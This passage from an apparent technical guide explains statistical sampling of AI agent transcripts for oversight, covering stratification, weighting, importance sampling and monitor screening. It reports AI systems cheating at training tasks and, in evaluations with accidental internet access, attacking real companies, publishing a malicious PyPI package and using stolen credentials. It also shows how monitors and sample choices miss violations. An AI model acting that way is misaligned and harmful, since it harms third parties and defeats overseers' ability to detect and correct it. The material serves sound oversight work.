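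The size of the estimate's error depends on whether the features that attract or repel reviewers are associated with violations. Suppose a tenth of the million transcripts are very long, and 6% of those contain a violation, compared with 0.44% of the rest, so the overall rate is 1%. If reviewers are a quarter as likely to open a very long transcript as a shorter one, the rate in their samples will average 0.59%.

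Reading more transcripts selected this way makes the reviewers more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose they find six violations in 1,000 transcripts. If they treat the sample as random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.3%, which includes the true rate. With 59 violations in 10,000 transcripts, the interval runs from about 0.45% to 0.76%, which excludes it.

Audit standards still permit haphazard selection. IAASA requires auditors who use it to avoid conscious bias, but Hall's participants were trying to select without bias and presumably thought they had succeeded. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* examined the methods of seven large British firms and found no significant deficiencies in how they met the objectives of the sampling standard. At some firms, the software that calculates the sample size also draws the items at random, while at others it only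 calculates the number and the auditors pick the items themselves. There seems to be little reason to pick items by hand once the population is in a computer.

### Reading too much into a few cases

Reviewers also tend to trust small samples more than they should. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1971) described an experiment on 20 people that had given a barely significant result, and asked professional researchers how likely it was that a repeat with ten people would also be significant. The median answer was 85%, while a reasonable answer is slightly under 50%.

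The same habit can mislead an overseer who compares deployments. Suppose two deployments both have violations in 5% of their transcripts, and a reviewer reads 20 from each. About a quarter of the time, one sample will contain at least two more violations than the other. A reviewer who finds three in one and one in the other may well report that the first deployment is three times as bad, and may find a plausible explanation in its system prompt.

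Such a report influences where people look next. Suppose deployments A and B both have violations in 2% of transcripts, and on a hunch the overseer has staff read 700 transcripts from A and 300 from B. They can expect to find 14 violations in A and six in B. If the overseer divides the next month's reading in proportion to the violations found, staff will again read 700 transcripts from A, and the hunch will seem to be confirmed every month. Dividing each deployment's violations by the number of its transcripts read would show that the rates are equal. But if the overseer moves all the reading to A, there is no rate for B, and B could get far worse without anyone noticing. Tax authorities have the same problem, and some audit a few returns at random to avoid it.

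Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes attention that followed known problems in roughly this way. Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat at its training tasks. It then built tools to monitor training for such behaviour and extended them with each generation of models. It also monitored its internal coding agents. It did less to monitor evaluations, the tests that it and its partners run on new models, and least of all those in partners' environments. Some high-risk evaluations had real-time monitoring, but Anthropic generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its most serious known incidents of 2026 took place in evaluations that an outside partner had built.

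### Anthropic's search for unauthorised access

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached systems it shouldn't have. Anthropic's researchers gathered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which they believed Claude could have gained internet access. There were too many to read, and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. On 30 July it reported three incidents.

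In each one, Claude was doing an exercise that required it to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the software people install for Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

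The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These came from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many non-cyber evaluations, training environments, subagent logs and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

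The January incident was an error in the frame rather than a misjudgment of the transcript, which was not among the 141,000 examined in July. Reading those transcripts twice, or with a better model, would not have found it, and a random sample of them would have had the same gap. Putting together a fuller set for an outside investigator exposed the gap.

A complete frame would not have prevented the errors Anthropic made in reviewing transcripts it did have. In July it described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After closer study, the researchers concluded that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real, and that they should not have inferred its beliefs from its statements alone. They also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but these would have missed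 the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

The scan of 481 million transcripts greatly reduces the chance that another large group of relevant transcripts went unexamined, but it is weaker evidence about how well they were reviewed. The collection included "many" non-cyber evaluations, which may not mean all. The UK AI Security Institute had separately reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to assess those transcripts later.

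In the review, it is reassuring that the search found all four known incidents again, but four is a small number. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Even this lower limit of 47% assumes that the known incidents are typical of the unknown ones and that nobody had them in mind when designing the search. The engineers probably did have them in mind, since it would have been unwise to ignore them.

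### What judgment does better

Despite its gaps, the July search was far better than a random sample would have been. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four of the runs. A random sample of 141,000 transcripts from the 481 million would have had about a 0.2% chance of including any of the seven. A 50% chance would have required a sample of about 45 million. Anthropic's researchers knew that a cybersecurity task and an internet connection made such an incident possible, and they used that knowledge to find three of the four incidents.

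Judgment can have this advantage only when violations are rare. If a proportion p of all transcripts contain a violation, a selection in which every transcript contains one finds 1/p times as many as a random sample of the same size. The gain is therefore at most tenfold when one transcript in ten contains a violation, and at most 5,000-fold for the overseer's deletions, which occur in 0.02% of transcripts. Choosing from the administrator transcripts yields 30 deletions instead of 0.2, a 150-fold gain.

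In a very small population, random selection has little advantage over judgment. Suppose the overseer can inspect three of the 20 deployments in depth, and agents have deleted data in four of them. Three deployments drawn at random will include none of the four about 49% of the time. If all three are clean, the overseer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only that 12 or more of the 20 have the problem, which almost anyone would have assumed without an audit. An overseer who knows which three deployments have write access to customer databases should inspect those and report what the staff found without projecting it to the others.

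Reviewers who don't yet know what they are looking for also need judgment. A person who notices something odd in one transcript can open the user's next session, compare runs with the same tool, and find a kind of failure that is not in any rubric. Following a lead this way leaves the selection probabilities unknown, but at that stage nobody is estimating a rate. Neyman also made an exception for studies of how one quantity depends on another, where picking cases with widely differing values of the second works better than drawing at random. An overseer who suspects that agents become careless in long runs will find out sooner by comparing very short transcripts with very long ones than by drawing a random sample, in which most transcripts may be of middling length.

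### Targeted and uniform selection at equal budgets

Two experiments from 2026 gave targeted and uniform selection the same budget. Neither used agent transcripts from real deployments, so they are indirect evidence.

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, looked for defects in 26.5 million Slovak web documents collected for training language models. They drew four samples of 300 documents and showed them to the same AI model. One sample was uniform. Each of the other three came from documents with one suspicious trait: a low score for being Slovak, disagreement among automated tools about their language, or many near-copies. The model then proposed filters, which are search rules that each pick out one kind of bad document across the whole collection.

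The researchers also ran an AI agent three times. It could search the collection and choose up to 300 documents to read as it went. A native speaker labelled samples of the documents the filters picked out, without knowing where each document came from. The researchers counted a filter as confirmed if at least half of its labelled documents were defective.

| Selection | Share of the collection eligible | Documents read | Filters confirmed | Found the largest defect | Cost of the AI model |
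|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 300 | 2 | Yes | $1.22 |
| Low language score | 0.49% | 300 | 4 | Yes | $1.03 |
| Tools disagree | 3.12% | 300 | 2 | Yes | $1.16 |
| Many near-copies | 0.23% | 300 | 2 | No | $1.06 |
| Agent, three runs | 100% | 173 to 197 | 2, 3 and 3 | Yes, each time | $2.21 to $2.84 |

Only one of the three targeted rules did better than uniform selection, and it did twice as well. A difference of two filters in single runs could easily be luck, so what each method found matters more than the totals.

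The largest defect was a set of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3% of the collection. A uniform sample of 300 contains about 16 of them on average, enough for the model to detect a pattern. The rule for finding near-copies missed them all because none had enough near-copies to qualify. A reviewer who read 300 documents flagged by that rule would have found real problems but missed the largest one.

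Targeting did better on rare defects. The low-score sample led to a network of adult pages with only 1,717 documents, and a uniform sample of 300 would contain one of those about 2% of the time. Only the agent produced confirmed filters for another family of adult spam. Each filter matched between 0.2% and 0.4% of the collection. The agent also reported a set of poor machine translations, but the native speaker found just one defective document among the 14 labelled, a rate no higher than in a random control group. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection method, because the agent could read whole documents and run searches, while the model saw only the first 400 characters of each document in the other samples.

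*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) found no advantage for targeting. Li took 12 to 18 short reasoning problems and varied how each was posed, for example by adding an irrelevant number or a tempting shortcut. A uniform method picked the variations at random, while a targeted method raised the probability of any variation that had been followed by a wrong answer. Some earlier versions of the targeted method also favoured certain variations from the start, but the version in the last comparison did not. Both methods used the same number of questions, and a reviewer then discarded apparent errors caused by formatting.

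Across three comparisons, the targeted method found 30 confirmed errors and the uniform method found 31, from 276 questions each. The targeted method found 15 errors to the uniform method's 17 in the first comparison, 2 to 3 in the second, and 13 to 11 in the third. The two methods mostly found the same errors. In the third comparison, both methods found 11 of the 12 distinct failing questions.

This result is a reason not to assume that following up past failures is efficient, but it is only weak evidence against targeting in general. About 11% of the questions produced an error, so the largest possible gain was about ninefold, and there were few variations to choose from. The method also learned slowly. In the version that began with no preferences, the first wrong answer raised the probability of choosing a variation from 33.3% to about 34.4%. It adapted only the wording, and both methods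 picked the problems at random. Someone who had worked out which problems were hard would probably have done better than either method.

The results are consistent with the arithmetic. It is hard to improve on uniform selection for failures that affect several percent of items, since a reviewer who reads a few hundred items will find them anyway. For rare failures, targeting can be much better if the reviewer's suspicion is right. Šuppa and colleagues had three reasonable suspicions, but acting on the one about near-copies would have hidden the most common defect.

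### Which failures a larger judgmental sample cures

Reading more transcripts reduces errors caused by chance. The reviewer who compared two deployments read 20 transcripts from each. With 200 from each, a gap of ten percentage points would almost never appear between deployments with the same rate. This also holds for judgmental picks, as long as the reviewer picks in the same way from both deployments and draws conclusions only about transcripts of that kind.

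It also fixes an incomplete search of a suspicious group. If the staff read all 5,000 administrator transcripts instead of 1,000, the count for the group is exact, apart from review errors, and how they chose the first 1,000 no longer matters. But they still won't find the other 50 deletions, which are outside the group.

A larger sample doesn't correct a preference for certain kinds of transcript, as Hall's experiments showed, unless the reviewers read nearly everything. Weighting can correct unequal chances of selection, but only if the overseer knows what they were and none was zero. A gap in the frame stays the same size however much of the frame one reads, and addressing it requires a second source of records. Reviewers who misread a type of violation will misread more cases of it in a larger sample. Where past findings decide what to read next, a bigger budget mostly leads to more readings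 in the same places. All of these problems can arise without anyone choosing transcripts to make a system look good.

Adding a small random sample to the judgmental one helps with several of these problems and loses little. Suppose that instead of reading 1,000 administrator transcripts, the overseer's staff read 900 of them and 100 transcripts drawn at random from the whole million. They can expect to find 27 deletions instead of 30, but they also have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any failure that affects 3% or more of the month's transcripts, including failures nobody had thought to look for.

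## Stratified and risk-weighted sampling

An overseer who reads 900 risky transcripts and 100 random ones is combining judgment with random sampling. A more systematic method is to use judgment to set each transcript's probability of selection, then draw transcripts at random according to those probabilities. Risky transcripts are then more likely to be selected than ordinary ones, but the result is still a probability sample.

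Suppose the overseer now counts violations of every kind, not only deletions. Before anyone reads the month's million transcripts, the staff label 10,000 of them high-risk, using records of what each agent had permission to do. Of these, 2,000 (20%) contain a violation, as do 495 (0.05%) of the other 990,000. The total is 2,495 violations, a rate of 0.2495%. The overseer knows the size of each group but not its violation rate, and can pay for 1,000 readings.

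### Dividing the readings between groups

The two groups are strata. If stratum h contains N_h of the N transcripts, the staff draw n_h of them at random and find a violation in a share p̂_h. The estimated overall rate weights each stratum by its size:

p̂ = Σ W_h × p̂_h, where W_h = N_h / N

The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, comes from:

SE² = Σ W_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h² / n_h

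S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. For a yes-or-no result it is about √(p_h(1 − p_h)), or 0.4 for the high-risk group and 0.022 for the rest.

The estimate is unbiased even if the strata come from a poor measure of risk. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped language models' answers by each model's stated confidence, which was often a very poor estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of its questions correctly, and the estimates from thousands of simulated partial audits still averaged very close to that figure.

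Proportional allocation, the simplest division, gives each stratum the same share of the readings as it has of the transcripts. The staff would read 10 high-risk transcripts and 990 others. The standard error is 0.145 percentage points, only slightly below the 0.158 from a simple random sample, because ten readings give a very imprecise estimate of the violation rate in a group with four fifths of the violations.

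Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to Neyman's 1934 paper, gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of readings:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j

N_h S_h, the group's size times its standard deviation, is 4,000 for the high-risk group and about 22,130 for the rest. The staff divide their 1,000 readings in that proportion, so they read 153 high-risk transcripts and 847 others. The standard error falls to 0.083 percentage points, about half that of a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 3,640 readings to do as well. Most of the readings still go to the low-risk group because any error in its estimated rate applies to 990,000 transcripts.

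The formula comes from comparing how much one more reading would help in each stratum. An extra reading in stratum h lowers SE² by about (W_h S_h / n_h)². If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a reading to the first improves the estimate, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal in every stratum. If a reading in stratum h takes time c_h, the overseer should allocate readings in proportion to N_h S_h / √c_h. High-risk transcripts that take four times as long to read as the others would get half as many readings, relative to the other strata, as they would if reading times were equal.

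Published gains are much smaller than in the overseer's example, where the mean squared error is 27% of that of uniform sampling. In the 2026 paper *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a version of the method based on predicted variation had about 84% of the error of uniform sampling, while equal and proportional allocation had about 91%. The gains are probably smaller because wrong answers are common on such tests. A group with 50% errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 and one with 20% errors has 0.4, so the formula gains little by treating them differently, whereas the overseer's two groups differ 18-fold.

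Equal allocation can make an estimate less accurate. With 200 labels, Choi and colleagues had a typical error of 4.56 percentage points when they gave every confidence level the same number of labels, compared with 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Some confidence levels contained very few answers, so labelling those answers did little to improve the estimate.

The overseer needs S_h to apply the formula but doesn't know it before reading. Overseers usually estimate it from a pilot sample, which works badly when violations are rare. A pilot of 100 low-risk transcripts would contain no violations 95% of the time. The estimated S_h would then be zero, and the formula would allot no further readings to the low-risk group, which is 99% of the population. A pessimistic guess is safer and adds little to the standard error. If the overseer guessed a violation rate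 of 0.2% for the low-risk group, four times the true rate, the staff would read 83 high-risk and 917 low-risk transcripts, with a standard error of 0.085 percentage points.

Rare violations also make the usual confidence interval unreliable. The 847 low-risk readings contain no violation about 65% of the time, and the estimated total is then around 2,000. One violation among them would add 1,169 to the estimate. An interval of 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side should contain the true total 95% of the time, but it does so only about 78% of the time. Choi and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't rely on the normal approximation, but for a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence it requires 1.8 million readings, more than there are transcripts. Reporting the two groups separately is better. If the low-risk sample contains no violations, the overseer can estimate about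 2,000 violations in the high-risk group and put a 95% upper limit of about 3,500 on those in the low-risk group.

### Finding violations, estimating their rate and weighing their harm

The best way to divide the 1,000 readings among strata when estimating a rate is a poor way to find violations. The next table compares several divisions.

| High-risk readings | Other readings | Violations found on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
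|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 2.5 | 0.145 |
| 153 | 847 | 31 | 0.083 |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 0.101 |
| 900 | 100 | 180 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | No estimate possible |

To find as many violations as possible, auditors need to consider only the violation rate in each group. A high-risk item is 400 times as likely as any other to contain a violation, so they should read only high-risk items until none are left. To estimate how common violations are, they also need to consider the size of each group and how uncertain the result of each reading is.

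Under the all-or-nothing policy, even if the staff had the budget to read all 10,000 high-risk transcripts, they would find 2,000 violations and miss the other 495. Choi and colleagues show how to calculate what the labels alone establish when nothing is known about unread items. In this case, the labels would establish that between 0.2% and 99.2% of the month's transcripts contain a violation.

An equal split is a good compromise in this example. It finds three times as many violations as Neyman allocation and raises the standard error by only about a fifth. Extra findings also become less useful, since engineers learn very little from the hundredth example of an agent skipping the same confirmation step.

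Severity changes both calculations. To find the most harm, the staff should read where the violation rate multiplied by the average harm per violation is highest. To estimate total harm, they should replace S_h in Neyman's formula with the standard deviation of harm. Suppose all violations within a group are equally harmful, and those in the high-risk group do ten times as much harm as the others. The best division for estimating harm is then 644 high-risk readings and 356 low-risk ones. If low-risk violations do ten times as much harm instead, the best division is 18 high-risk readings and 982 low-risk ones. In both cases, the staff would still find more harm by reading the high-risk group, because a low-risk violation would have to be more than 400 times as harmful as a high-risk one before reading the low-risk group found more.

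Some transcripts are too important to leave to random selection. Suppose 50 of the high-risk transcripts come from agents that could make payments. The staff can put these in a separate stratum and read all of them. Because n_h then equals N_h, the factor (1 − n_h/N_h) is zero and the stratum adds no sampling error. Dividing the other 950 readings among the remaining strata in the same proportions as before raises the standard error by only about 3%.

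### Weights for unequal chances

Strata are a special case of a more general method in which every transcript can have its own chance of selection. If transcript i has a chance π_i of entering the sample, and y_i is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is:

estimated total = Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the sample

Each violation in the population enters the sample with probability π_i and counts as 1/π_i if it does, so on average it contributes exactly one to the estimate. If the staff read 153 high-risk transcripts and 847 others, each high-risk transcript has a 1.53% chance of selection and a weight of about 65. Any other transcript has a 0.086% chance and a weight of about 1,169. If they find 31 high-risk violations and one other, the estimate is 31 × 65.36 + 1,169, or about 3,195 violations.

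An overseer who forgot the weights would divide 32 by 1,000 and report 3.2%, about 13 times the true rate. The staff should therefore record each transcript's selection probability when they draw the sample and store it with the result, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later.

Financial auditors use unequal chances in monetary-unit sampling. The auditor draws individual dollars and examines the item that each selected dollar belongs to. For a population with total recorded value B and n selections, the interval is J = B/n, and an item recorded at b_i has a selection probability of:

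π_i = b_i / J, or 1 if b_i is at least J

In the AICPA's example of $2 million in purchases, 40 selections give an interval of $50,000. The auditor is certain to examine the five large purchases, worth $1.6 million together, if each exceeds $50,000. About eight selections fall among the 400 small purchases, worth $400,000 together. If one of those is recorded at $1,000 and should have been $600, it is overstated by 40%, and the auditor projects an overstatement of 40% of the interval, or $20,000.

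This method is well suited to detecting overstatement because an item with a large recorded value can be overstated by a large amount. It is weak at detecting understatement because an item recorded too low has too small a chance of selection.

An overseer could adapt monetary-unit sampling by selecting actions instead of dollars. In a month with 100 million actions and 1,000 selections, a transcript of 100 actions would have a 0.1% chance of selection, and one of 1,000 actions would have a 1% chance. This is efficient if violations become more likely with every action. But a five-action run in which an agent deletes a database would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of selection. The number of actions measures the opportunity for harm but does not cap its severity, whereas an item's recorded value caps how much it can be overstated.

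### Sampling by exposure

Social media platforms sample by exposure, the number of times people saw an item. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter its sample as a post seen once. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar method for YouTube, which draws views at random and has reviewers check the videos to estimate the share of views that went to rule-breaking ones.

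Platforms can weight samples by risk as well as exposure. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, for some violations the company samples views at a higher rate where the violation is more likely, for example in Groups if it is more common there than in the main feed. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on their prevalence.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give the full method that Pinterest uses every day. If item j received C_j views and Y_j is 1 when it breaks a rule, the quantity of interest is:

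θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

A safety model gives each item a risk score s_j. In the main version of the design, the chance of drawing an item on any one draw, p_j, is proportional to C_j × (s_j + ε), where ε is a small positive number that keeps every viewed item in the draw. The estimate then removes the effect of the unequal chances:

θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j / p_j) / Σ (C_j / p_j), summed over the draws

Pinterest uses the risk score to help choose which items to examine, but a separate language model decides whether each one breaks a rule. Over a year of use in three policy areas, adding the risk score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. When Pinterest replaces the model that produces the scores, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree within their uncertainty, which AI overseers could easily do too.

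Weighting by exposure, or the number of people who see an output, would make little difference for chatbot replies, because usually only one person reads each reply. An agent's work can reach far more people, as when it publishes a help article that 50,000 customers read. An overseer should sample such articles by readership to estimate what share of customers received false information, but weight every article equally to estimate how often the agent writes false information.

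The published ranges cover only sampling error. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The two ranges don't overlap, so a reader who assumed they covered all the uncertainty would have concluded that users were seeing more of this content.

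### Forming strata for AI transcripts

A useful stratum contains transcripts with similar chances of a violation. According to Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, ISA 530 has the same aim of reducing variability within each group, so that the sample can be smaller without increasing sampling risk. The standard suggests dividing items by monetary value or by a sign of risk, such as the age of an unpaid invoice. The overseer must be able to assign every transcript to exactly one stratum before the staff draw the sample, so the strata must be based on information available for all million transcripts.

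| Feature | Source of the label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool permissions | Configuration records | Shows what an agent could do, not what it tried |
| Autonomy | Number of actions between human approvals | People may approve actions without reading them |
| Novelty | Date of a new model, tool or customer group | Unusual requests can come from old customers |
| Length | Count of actions or tokens | Long transcripts also cost more to read |
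| User vulnerability | Account type, or a classifier for signs of crisis | Users may not reveal their age or condition |
| Error messages | Text search of tool outputs | Harmful actions often succeed without an error |

Tool permissions are probably the best starting point for defining strata, because they are easy to obtain, known before the agent runs and directly related to possible harm. A monitor's flags can also define strata, but the overseer then has to estimate what the monitor missed.

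Using all six yes-or-no features at once would create 64 groups. Each would get about 16 of the 1,000 readings, which is too few, and some would contain almost no transcripts. The overseer could instead combine the features into one risk score and divide it into a few bands. In the tests that compared allocations for language models, five strata was at or near the best number across budgets, but those tests used exam questions rather than agent runs.

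The log-analysis guide by Dubois and colleagues, whose work the UK AI Security Institute led, offers more ideas for where to look. Besides oversampling rare but critical conversations, it suggests sampling:

- runs of different lengths, and runs close to a limit on messages or tokens;
- scores just above or just below the pass mark, and tasks whose scores vary widely between attempts;
- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found an unintended shortcut;
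- cases in which a model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones.

These are sensible ways to explore. The guide recommends basing conclusions on statistics for the whole population rather than on chosen examples, but it includes no step to correct for the oversampling.

That step can change the result considerably. In the guide's example, mental health crises make up 5% of conversations. If the staff read 100 of these and 100 others, and find a harmful reply in ten of the crisis conversations and one of the others, the unweighted rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5%. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%.

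The overseer can report the second figure only after labelling all the conversations, counting each group and sampling at random from both. Staff must also judge every selected conversation by the same rule. The guide suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, which is useful for exploration, but a count made that way would miss violations in the middle. If a classifier supplied the crisis label, its mistakes don't invalidate the overall rate, because the strata are defined by the label. However, the 10% then describes conversations labelled as a crisis, not all real crises.

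### Importance sampling for rare model behaviour

Sampling a log can't measure a behaviour so rare that the log may contain no examples. Researchers who can run the model themselves have another option, importance sampling. They generate outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then weight each output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For k outputs x_i:

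estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, p is the output's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered model. The ratio p/q works like the inverse-probability weight in a sample of transcripts.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model does so once in five. Among 500 outputs from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

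Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made five small open models less likely to refuse by adding a vector to their internal activations. They tested 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times. Importance sampling matched the probabilities from this brute-force method with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

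The comparison covers only part of the range where the method would be most useful. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so they had little check on estimates far below one in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the estimate. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about a deployment unless the overseer also samples the ways users phrase their requests.

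Xun and colleagues had a better check, because their 50 million responses to each prompt gave them nearly exact probabilities. Their best method, which used altered models, was off by a factor of about four on average, or slightly over three when they blended the altered model with the original. Building each altered model took millions of runs. Two methods that relied on special prompts took less compute but were off by factors of roughly 20 to 90.

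Most poorly matched models gave estimates that were too low. For example, an altered model may swear in one typical way while the original swears in several others. Those other outputs would have very large weights in the estimate, but the altered model rarely produces them, so they are usually missing from the sample. An overseer should therefore be cautious about accepting a very low estimate as proof of safety. The method also requires the output probabilities, and the version by Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. Their tests involved single replies, and matching two models over a long agent run would probably be much harder.

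### How weighted samples go wrong

A wrong risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose the high-risk label is unrelated to violations, and both groups have a rate of 0.2495%. Reading 153 high-risk transcripts and 847 others would give a standard error of 0.170 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.158 from a simple random sample. An equal split would give 0.221. A moderate preference for risky transcripts therefore loses little precision if the risk label is wrong. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly concludes that allocation by automatic scores can help or harm, depending on whether the scores track real variation in human judgments.

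Dobi and colleagues publish an effective sample size beside their estimates to show how uneven the weights are. For weights a_i, it is (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i². The formula ignores where the violations are, so it gives the 153 and 847 readings an effective size of 864, although they are worth about 3,640 random readings. In this example, 864 is the number of random readings the sample would be worth if the risk label were useless, so it is a helpful warning but a poor measure of what a good label achieves.

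Extreme weights are a bigger problem than a mediocre risk score. With 900 high-risk readings and 100 others, each low-risk transcript has a weight of 9,900. About 95% of the time, the 100 low-risk readings contain no violation, and the estimate is around 2,000. About 5% of the time they contain at least one, and the estimate jumps to 11,900 or more. The estimates average out to the true 2,495 over many samples, but any single estimate is unlikely to be near it. When the low-risk readings contain no violation, the usual interval is about 1,750 to 2,250, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Dobi and colleagues report a milder form of the problem, where a few heavily weighted items can disproportionately affect a day's estimate when violations are very rare. Giving low-risk transcripts a minimum chance of selection limits the weights.

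Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of selection, because an item's weight is one divided by its selection probability. A rule that selects only transcripts above a risk threshold gives all other transcripts a probability of zero. Pinterest avoids this by adding ε and by assigning a typical score to items that lack one, so that new content can still enter the sample. Meta accepts incomplete coverage. Its published rates exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram and cover the parts of its services that supply more than 90% of views. An AI developer may have similar reasons to exclude confidential customer data, but its overseer should name the excluded group beside the rate. A tiny chance of selection is little better than none, because a transcript with a one-in-a-billion chance formally meets the requirement for probability sampling, but reviewers will almost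 certainly never read it.

Moving transcripts between strata after seeing the results can bias an estimate even if the original sample was drawn correctly. Suppose the staff find 31 high-risk violations and one low-risk violation, then decide after reading the low-risk one that it should have been labelled high-risk. Changing its weight from 1,169 to 65 lowers the estimated total from about 3,195 violations to about 2,100. The original label may well be wrong, but the staff would have to correct it for every similar transcript, read or unread, and recalculate the selection probabilities. Otherwise, they would be relabelling only the low-risk transcripts that contain violations.

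Searching a sample for patterns causes the same problem. Suppose a random sample contains three violations and the log records 40 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of half the transcripts. By chance, about ten of those features will have the same value for all three violations. A developer could choose one, such as whether the run began before noon, and present half of the deployment as free of violations. The pattern might be real, but confirming it requires new data. The overseer should define the new stratum in writing and draw a fresh random sample from both inside and outside it.

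## Screening every transcript by machine and sampling what remains

The overseer's staff can read 1,000 of the month's million transcripts, but a language model can scan all of them. In two-phase review, the model serves as a monitor that scores every transcript and flags those that look like violations. Staff then read all or a random part of the flagged transcripts, along with an elusion sample, a random sample of the unflagged ones. Lawyers run the same check when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, to estimate how many relevant documents eluded the search.

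The flagged and unflagged transcripts are two strata. If the monitor flags F transcripts and leaves U unflagged, the staff read a random *a* of the flagged ones and find *x* violations, then read a random *b* of the unflagged ones and find *y*. They scale up each result to the size of its group:

caught = F × x/a

missed = U × y/b

violation rate = (caught + missed) / (F + U)

sensitivity = caught / (caught + missed)

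The ratio x/a is the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are real violations. The ratio y/b is the elusion rate.

The month contains 2,495 violations of all kinds. Suppose the monitor flags 5,000 transcripts and 1,500 of those are violations, so the other 995 are among the 995,000 unflagged transcripts. The monitor's precision is 30%, its sensitivity is 60% and the elusion rate is 0.1%. The overseer knows none of these figures and has staff read 400 flagged transcripts and 600 unflagged ones.

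The flagged sample gives a good estimate of the violations the screen catches. It contains about 120, which scales to 1,500 among all flagged transcripts. The sample of 600 unflagged transcripts has a 55% chance of containing no violations, in which case the screen's estimated sensitivity is 100%. One violation in that sample lowers the estimate to 47%, and two lower it to 31%. If the flagged sample contains 120 violations, no number of violations in the unflagged sample gives an estimate close to the true sensitivity of 60%.

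An upper limit is less misleading than an estimate here. If all 600 sampled unflagged transcripts are clean, the overseer can put a 95% upper limit of 0.5% on the elusion rate, which allows about 4,960 missed violations. If the count of 1,500 caught violations is treated as exact, the monitor's sensitivity is then at least 23%. To show a sensitivity of at least s, the staff need to review about 3 × U × s / (caught × (1 − s)) unflagged transcripts and find no violations, where U is the total number of unflagged transcripts. For a sensitivity of 90%, they need to review about 17,900.

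### What the flagged transcripts alone can show

Many reviewers read only the transcripts the monitor flags, because they expect to find violations there. This gives a good estimate of the monitor's precision but no information about the violations it misses. In each row below, reviewers would see the same 5,000 flagged transcripts and find the same 1,500 violations.

| Violations among the 995,000 unflagged | Precision | Sensitivity | Violation rate for the month |
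|---|---|---|---|
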